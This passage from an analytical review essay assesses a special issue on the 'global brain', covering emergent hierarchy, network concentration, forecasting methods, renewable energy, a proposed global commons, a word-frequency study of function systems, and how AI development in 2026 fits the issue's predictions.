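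Opposition in this model is also harsher than the name suggests. Both versions start from the same distribution, and one agent ends up with 700 units in the first, so the total must be at least 700. The agents take about a tenth of the total in each round, which is at least about 70 units. If nobody has more than 6 units, taking that much must ruin at least a dozen agents in a single round. A society run this way would be more equal, but people could not count on keeping anything they had built up.

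A more basic problem is that the agents always know whom to oppose, so the simulation models how to stop a rising dictator. Under not-my-meta-system, the case that worries Busseniers most, there is no richest agent to attack because the structure dominates everyone.

Earlier simulations by Busseniers give a reason to expect hierarchy even when people are free to choose. In *Hierarchical organization versus self-organization* (2014), a hierarchical network performed best and a random one worst, but the hierarchical network also had more inequality and friction. If people keep whatever performs best, as the selection argument implies, they may well keep the hierarchical network despite its inequality.

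### Temporary hierarchies and lasting power

Veitas and Weinbaum put their hope in temporary structures. In *Living Cognitive Society*, they call society "viscous", meaning partly fluid and partly stable. Armies and factories are mostly hierarchical, while dialects and religious beliefs overlap and blend. Groups form when some people coordinate more closely with one another than with everyone else, and dissolve when that coordination weakens. Veitas and Weinbaum call these processes integration and disintegration, and regard hierarchies as temporary "islands of stability".

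They also give a reason to doubt that people will choose technologies that serve their collective well-being. Some people want growth and exploration, others want safety and preservation, and often no single value system can accommodate both. People would then have no common standard for choosing technologies.

In the Vienna abstract of *Living Cognitive Society*, Veitas and Weinbaum describe the global brain as an ecology of competing and cooperating agencies, which "ensures that obsolete hierarchies get eventually disintegrated". The word "ensures" is too strong, because the same process could destroy a good hospital and spare an obsolete permit office. "Eventually" may also be a long time. Veitas and Weinbaum compare stability to a photograph, in which moving objects disappear if the exposure is long enough. On that scale an empire that lasts three centuries is a blur, but generations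 live and die under it. Veitas and Weinbaum leave distributed governance, which would focus on coordinating processes instead of stable institutions, to future research, so they do not explain how people could dissolve a hierarchy that defends itself.

Unequal influence can also arise without any ruler or plan. Busseniers's thesis includes a standard model of network growth in which each newcomer prefers to link to members who already have many links. The probability of choosing member i is kᵢ/Σkⱼ, where kᵢ is the number of links i has and the sum covers all members. If one website has 90 links and its only rival has 10, the next newcomer has a 90 percent chance of linking to the first. When this happens many times in a large network, a few hubs end up with very many links. Heylighen's proposed mechanism for the global brain, in which useful links grow stronger, could easily have the same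 effect, because a link can only prove useful if challenges already travel along it.

Rosenblum (2017), in *Power and politics*, accepts that humanity is a superorganism and that the network could make it more democratic. But Rosenblum argues that a very small percentage of the population has most of the influence, which leads to poor collective decisions and may prevent a true global brain from emerging. This matters for the selection argument because if a few people do most of the selecting, the surviving technologies will tend to suit them.

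Rosenblum fears that the network will never form, while Busseniers fears that it will form and nobody will be able to resist it. Rosenblum wants communities to use the global brain concept deliberately to reform how they share information and make decisions. But the people who benefit from the present arrangement would have to agree to the reform or lose a fight over it.

In his objection about ownership, Peters identifies some of the people who do the selecting. He concludes that whoever owns the undersea cables "will govern the internet". According to an analysis he cites, the number of cables partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had grown eightfold in five years. Its author warned that the owners could charge smaller competitors more for bandwidth.

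Cable owners can affect which services survive on the network, since a service that users would prefer can fail because it cannot afford the connection. "Govern" is still too strong a word for this power, because states license cables and can regulate prices, although Peters doubts that antitrust law will be strong enough. By 2026 a few firms also controlled the most capable AI systems, so the same concern applies to AI.

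### Codes that enable and confine

Heylighen returned to the subject in 2026 in *The Self-Organization of Coordinating Codes*, a reply to the linguist Nick Enfield. Enfield had argued that shared codes, such as languages and institutions, are both an "exoskeleton" that lets people act together and what the sociologist Max Weber called an "iron cage". Heylighen largely agrees and explains how such a cage can form without anyone building it.

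A code, in his terms, is a shared set of categories with rules for what to do in each case. His main example is a series of simulations by the computer scientist Luc Steels, in which software agents meet in random pairs and name things. An agent's preference for a word strengthens when its partner uses the same word and weakens when its partner uses a different one. Eventually all the agents use the same words. The more agents use a word, the harder it becomes to use a different one. People also add pressure to conform through punishment, outrage and shame, and they tend to imitate whoever is powerful or prestigious.

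Heylighen concedes a good deal to Busseniers here. He describes an order that nobody controls but that still confines people, and in which the powerful have more influence because people copy them.

He sees technology as the way out. People can remember only a limited number of concepts and rules, so they have to force a complicated world into a few categories. The web and AI could remove this limit. Machines would then apply the formal codes, and people could deal with one another playfully and intuitively, in a utopia he calls "Return to Eden".

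Technology could loosen some codes. A form that offers only "married" or "single" fits many lives badly, and software could handle far more variants than a clerk can. Software that translates between vocabularies might also reduce the pressure to conform, because outsiders would cause less friction. But handing a rule over to a machine does not give people the power to change it. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit saves its driver from watching for signs, but it also prevents speeding to a hospital. Human forgetfulness has also protected people, since no staff of clerks could enforce a million rules.

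Busseniers had anticipated this hope in the Vienna abstract, *Let's interPlay! Does Co-Evolution Enable or Constraint?*, which warned that without liberating tendencies in society "even the most liberating technology will evolve to serve the current system". The thesis gives biofuel as an example. People first ran their cars on used cooking oil, but then large companies saw a profit and planted whole fields for fuel, which left less land for food. Busseniers was asking for a share in making the rules. Heylighen's reply offers relief from the burden of following them, but he does not explain who would write the codes that machines apply, or how people who objected to one could change it.

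## What kind of forecast the issue makes, and how it has fared

People who study the future do at least three things. Some predict what will happen. Some explore several possible futures without choosing among them, much as a map can show which streets a one-meter flood and a two-meter flood would cover. Others make normative forecasts, describing a future they think desirable and working out how to reach it, as a city does when it plans to be free of cars by 2040.

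Events can refute a prediction if it is specific enough. An exploratory forecast fails if it leaves out a possibility that mattered. A normative forecast can be sound even if it never comes true, but critics can object that the proposed steps wouldn't lead to the future it describes or that people wouldn't like living in that future.

The special issue contains all three kinds, sometimes in the same paper. In *New consciousness*, Breyer, Heinonen and Ruotsalainen (2017) describe a society they hope for but consider improbable, while Last predicts trouble for workers and then proposes a remedy.

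| Claim | Made by | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Internet is becoming the nervous system of one global society | Heylighen and Lenartowicz | Prediction without a date | More connection, but no better handling of shared problems |
| Automation could disrupt work on a large scale by about 2020–2025 | Last | Prediction with a date | Little disruption by 2025 |
| Co-evolution with technology may enable people or constrain them | Busseniers | Exploration | An important outcome that fits neither description |
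| New values and renewable energy bring humanity back within the planet's limits | Breyer and colleagues | Normative | A technical obstacle, or the same result without new values |
| Shared resources replace much of the state and the market | Last | Normative | Commons that cannot handle scarce goods on a world scale |
| Offer networks take over much of what money does | Heylighen; the Goertzels | Normative | People who have the software and still prefer money |

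Problems arise when an author switches between kinds of forecast without saying so. Last, for example, says that people cannot prevent or control the technological transition but can guide it. The first claim is a prediction, and the second belongs to a normative forecast. The institutions he wants to build around the machines would not be inevitable even if the machines were.

### One frame for many trends

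The Brussels group describes its method in CLEA's *Global brain and the future information society*. It extrapolates from the present information society, assuming that its technology will become more widespread, powerful and intelligent, and then uses the global brain as a "guiding metaphor" for where this leads. The editors of the special issue do the same in the passage that Peters quotes. They say the Internet is getting faster, smarter and more encompassing, and they read these three trends as the growth of one organ.

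Comparing society to an organism lets the contributors discuss energy, jobs and money as parts of one development. It also allows a long-term forecast where a technical one would be hopeless, since nobody can say which devices people will use in 2060. The comparison can also suggest new forecasts. Bodies have a circulation and an immune system, so Heylighen looked for social counterparts. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he expected an automated distribution network and a computer immune system within the coming decades.

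But the analogy between society and a body gives no dates for the forecast, and it can lead readers to overlook features of society that bodies lack, such as companies renting communication networks from their competitors.

The editors study trends "to anticipate them and to direct them towards the most desirable outcomes", in words that Roth and colleagues quote. Heylighen calls the second task guided self-organization, which means setting up programs and institutions that steer the network somewhat but leave it free to find unforeseen solutions. He has admitted that the hard part is deciding what people want from the network.

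### New values and a solar-powered world

Breyer is a professor of solar economy in Finland, and his two co-authors are futures researchers. They start from an estimate that human activity requires 140 percent of what the Earth can supply and absorb, which is possible for a time by drawing down the Earth's reserves. If the Earth's capacity stayed the same, demand would have to fall by about 29 percent to return to the limit, but it is rising.

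Breyer and colleagues criticize an unsustainable energy system and the values underlying it, which prize material growth and treat nature as a stock of resources. In their scenario, people accept the planet's limits and pursue "neo-growth", which is social, immaterial and "spiritual". The world begins changing its energy supply immediately and completes a fully sustainable system in the second half of the century. They write that the technology already exists and that its cost is no obstacle. They doubt that humankind will change its thinking in this way, but warn that nearly all the other options might end in collapse.

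The Finnish project Neo-Carbon Energy developed "New Consciousness" as one of four scenarios for 2050. According to *Radical Transformation in a Distributed Society*, the scenarios differ in whether peer-to-peer cooperation is corporate or communal and whether people's ecological awareness is pragmatic or deep. Robots and computing advance furthest in "New Consciousness". People share information and resources worldwide and have a collective consciousness, supported by virtual reality and rudimentary brain-to-brain communication. The other scenarios feature radical start-ups, giant technology companies, and do-it-yourself engineers in local communities trying to survive an ecological collapse.

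Heinonen and Karjalainen describe the four scenarios as "testbeds" for the kinds of futures people want, and all four illustrate the same emission-free vision, so the scenarios are exploratory. The special issue presents one of them, the scenario based on a collective consciousness, as the alternative to collapse. This makes it a normative forecast and also weakens it, because if start-ups or giant companies could also build a clean energy system, the world may not need a collective consciousness to get one.

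Progress so far supports the same conclusion. Renewables supplied 32 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2025*. That is far from a fully renewable system, and electricity is only part of energy use, since most vehicles and many furnaces still burn fuel. But the deadline is decades away, and Breyer has become more ambitious about solar power. In a separate paper, Breyer (2017) estimated that the world would need at least 42 terawatts of solar capacity in the long term. A later scenario from his team, reported in pv magazine's *Solar may cover 75% of global electricity demand by 2050* (2021), has about 63 terawatts by 2050, with solar providing 76 percent of electricity and 69 percent of all primary energy.

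Falling prices seem to explain much of this, and people can choose renewable electricity because it is cheapest, without adopting a new worldview. Whether renewables can meet all energy needs is still disputed. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2024) describes a growing debate between supporters of fully renewable systems and those who expect some fossil and nuclear energy to remain, together with carbon removal.

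Values may matter more outside the power sector. *Prosperity within limits* (2026) models a world in which every country reaches an income of 60,000 euros per person by 2100, close to that of today's richest countries. Warming stays below 2°C only if the energy transition is fast and people also work fewer hours, eat differently and spend more on immaterial things. This scenario is close to neo-growth and is the best support for Breyer and colleagues' view that technology alone won't be enough, but it doesn't require anything like a global brain.

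### Last's case for a global commons

Last expected general-purpose robots, machine learning and networked devices to displace many workers and widen the gap in income and wealth. He thought national governments and markets would be unable to manage these changes, so the world would need a new level of political organization.

Last builds on an older paper by Heylighen, which divides globalization into growing connections and the emergence of global institutions to regulate them. In an extract in P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, he argues that the connections are growing more or less by themselves while the institutions appear to be "totally non-existent". He expects somebody to fill that gap and dislikes the two leading candidates.

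Last discusses two approaches to advanced AI, the free market and central control. Last attributes to the inventor Ray Kurzweil the view that market competition will produce godlike machines and then abundance for everyone, so that people need only wait. Last associates central control with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* and had spoken at the United Nations about the risk that advanced AI poses to human existence. Last objects that Bostrom spoke only about such risks and therefore only about rigid control. Last fears that in practice this would give power to closed elite groups, or to a global state that develops the technology in secret and stops everyone else from developing it openly.

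The worry about secrecy is reasonable, because a small group that nobody can inspect may misuse what it controls. But Last too quickly assumes that control implies a global state. Governments restrict dangerous pathogens and nuclear material through licenses, inspections and treaties, without a world government. His criticism also leaves Bostrom's question unanswered. If a technology could do catastrophic harm, opening it to everyone is not obviously safer than restricting it.

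Last's alternative is a commons with two parts. In the automated commons, machines would provide basic services such as farming, transport, energy and health care. Everyone would have access to these services, and no small group would own the machines. In the collaborative commons, people would exchange skills and goods through offer networks. Last wants to get there gradually and democratically, partly by turning multinational companies into commons institutions, and unlike Marx he does not count on a workers' revolution.

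He lists serious obstacles in the passage that P2P Foundation's *Global Brain as Mechanism for the Global Commons* reproduces. Some resources are scarce, so one person's use leaves less for others. Somebody has to build and maintain the system, and powerful interests want the opposite. He leaves the solution to later work and recommends starting with the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water.

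Last's call for universal access fits poorly with Ostrom's findings. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that long-lasting commons had clear boundaries. Users knew who was entitled to the resource, watched one another, and punished those who took too much. Universal access would remove the boundaries. That hardly matters for software, since copies are nearly free, but a commons of eight billion people would need some other way to ration farmland or hospital beds.

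### Last's dates and the job market

Last predicted that automation would disrupt work on a large scale by 2025, but this had not happened by then. His prediction is one of the few in the issue that can already be checked.

The decade's one enormous disruption came from the COVID-19 pandemic, which closed businesses and drove unemployment in the United States to almost 15 percent in April 2020. The rate fell below 5 percent by the end of 2021 and stayed there through 2025, even though language models had come into wide use by then.

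A low overall unemployment rate can hide trouble in particular occupations or among people starting a career. The cause of that trouble may also be hard to identify. If cooks and junior programmers both have more difficulty finding work, something besides AI is probably at least partly responsible.

If Last was predicting large-scale disruption by 2025, he was wrong about the scale. But he wrote only that the decade "could" see such disruption, which no outcome can refute. Unemployment figures also don't test the other half of his forecast, which concerns inequality of income and wealth. Even if mass unemployment arrived later, say in 2035, it would not help his larger argument much. It would create a need for some new policy, but governments could respond with taxes and benefits instead of a commons.

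### Two centuries of word counts

Last also assumes that the market has come to dominate modern life. Roth and colleagues thought researchers accept such large trends too easily, and tried to test whether society has become less religious, more economic, more political and more dominated by mass media.

The researchers followed Luhmann in dividing modern society into "function systems", such as politics, religion, science and the economy, and used ten of them. For each of six languages (English, Spanish, Russian, French, German and Italian), they listed the 10,000 most frequent words in Google's collection of digitized books. At least two researchers went through each list and picked out words that belonged to only one system. They rejected "university", for instance, because it belongs to both education and science. They then combined the five most frequent words for each system and plotted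 how often these appeared from 1800 to 2000. The English words for the economy were "business", "economic", "money", "company" and "cost".

Religion declined in all six languages after the mid-19th century, though much less in Spanish and Italian than in English. Politics ranked first in every language from the First World War at the latest. The economy never ranked first in any language, and its best rank in 2000 was second, in French. Roth and colleagues therefore cautiously confirmed that society had become more secular, confirmed that it had become more political, and rejected the other two trends. They concluded that calling modern societies capitalist is untenable if this means that the economy matters more than everything else.

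That conclusion is too strong for the method. Books may discuss politics constantly because people argue about it, while rent and wages shape daily life without being written about as much. The ranking also depends on which words are counted. In the whole English collection, the five religious words and the five economic words each total about 300 million appearances, so replacing a single word could reverse their order. The religious words include "St." in English and "San" in Spanish, which also appear in many city names.

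Roth and colleagues cite the peaks in politics during the two world wars as a sign that the method works. But in four of the six languages, one of the five political words is "war" or its equivalent, so a wartime peak is almost guaranteed. German is better evidence, since its list has no such word and politics still rose sharply around the First World War. The Spanish list has no such word either, and politics doesn't peak there during the wars, though Spain was neutral in both.

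They acknowledge several other limits. They counted uses of only five words per system, without considering context. The collection holds one copy of each book, so a prolific author counts for more than an influential one. They also left out Chinese and Hebrew, and the data end in 2000, before most people were online.

The paper calls its counts a "global brain wave measurement" and treats the books as the brain's memory. Yet the counts would be the same if there were no global brain and the books stood in separate libraries. The paper's starting hypothesis was that all function systems had been equally important. Rejecting it shows that writers paid more attention to some subjects than to others, but does not show whether the writers, readers and machines form one intelligent system.

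### Intelligence from millions of people, owned by a few companies

The Brussels group expected intelligence to grow from the bottom up, with no one in control. On one reading, AI in 2026 has gone the other way. A few companies build the strongest models, because few others can spend billions of dollars on the large data centers and specialized chips needed to train and run them. This looks much more like the concentration that Rosenblum and Peters feared. It also resembles the Finnish scenario in which giant technology companies build much of the energy infrastructure.

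On the other reading, the models are the global brain's best achievement so far. They learned from the writing of millions of people, most of whom never met and none of whom planned the outcome. Many models now work together, passing partly solved problems to one another much as agents do in Heylighen's challenge propagation.

Both readings are accurate. The models' knowledge came from many people, but a few companies decide what the models do with it. Under the issue's definition, a widely shared origin isn't enough, because the ability has to arise from ongoing interaction. A trained model can answer many questions without an Internet connection. Teams of agents come closer to meeting the definition, but often all the members are copies of one company's model.

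The issue was largely right about where the intelligence would come from but, so far, largely wrong about who would control it. If one leading company shut down its models, its competitors could replace most of the lost ability. But if the few strongest developers all stopped, the millions of people who wrote the training texts could not replace the models.

### The techno-social dilemma and the Third Story

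Heylighen's outlook has changed too. In 2017 he and Lenartowicz answered the dystopian fears and looked forward to a more "synergetic" society built on offer networks. During the pandemic he and his colleague Shima Beigi wrote a paper with a less confident title, *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web: Healthy or Toxic?* The biologist David Sloan Wilson later discussed the subject with them in *Collective Consciousness and the Web* (Wilson, Heylighen and Beigi, 2022).

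In *The Third Story*, presented at a 2023 conference in Berkeley, Heylighen uses the name "techno-social dilemma" for the anxiety, depression and despair of the information age. He traces them to a loss of what the sociologist Aaron Antonovsky called the sense of coherence. People who have it find the world comprehensible, believe they can cope with it, and have goals they think worth pursuing.

The fullest account is Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024), in *The Third Story of the Universe*, in a version dated April 2025. They partly blame the network itself, because more connection can leave people more confused. Phones and social media flood people with disconnected fragments, and simplified, emotional and false information spreads most easily. This is a large concession from Heylighen, who had described the Internet as a nervous system that reduces friction.

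They propose a worldview called the Third Story as the remedy. The First Story is religion, which gives life meaning but no longer explains the universe well. The Second is Newton's mechanistic science, which explains and predicts but offers no values. In the Third, the universe organizes itself into ever more complex and conscious wholes, from particles to cells to societies, and people are encouraged to help by seeking synergy, in which all sides gain.

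Heylighen and colleagues are more careful about prediction here than the 2017 introduction was. They write that evolution follows no fixed path, so nobody can predict its outcome. They also again account for free riders, which were missing from the 2017 definition, and accept that a cooperating whole needs ways to control them. They still consider humanity a superorganism, but a poorly integrated one with a lot of conflict.

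They make one general prediction, that unfit arrangements will not last. This is nearly true by definition, since "unfit" largely means unable to last. They give it some content by naming conflict, resource exhaustion and the build-up of toxic waste. But they concede that evolution does not immediately remove relationships in which one side gains what the other loses. An unjust arrangement could therefore survive for a very long time.

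They remain optimists. Their main example is the pandemic, when scientists around the world shared data, sequenced an unknown virus and developed vaccines in record time. This is probably the best evidence for distributed intelligence the group has offered, because no single laboratory or government did it all. They note that the pandemic also set off many conspiracy theories. On climate change, they expect cheap renewable energy to replace fossil fuels eventually. They think confidence and enthusiasm are missing. Breyer and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2017 that the tools exist and the obstacle is in people's minds, but they considered success improbable.

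Heylighen has since applied this optimism to AI. In spring 2026, he argued in his online newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, that language models are not sentient and that this matters for judging whether they threaten humanity's existence.

The special issue has had a modest reception. In 2025 RePEc's index listed 14 citations for Breyer and colleagues, seven for Heylighen and Lenartowicz, and six for Last. Last developed his ideas in a doctoral thesis and book, P2P Foundation's *Global Brain Singularity* (2020). Breyer and colleagues' paper is mostly about energy and values, so its citations may reflect little interest in the global brain. The index concentrates on economics and misses many citations in other fields, especially ones such as education, where Peters published his editorial.
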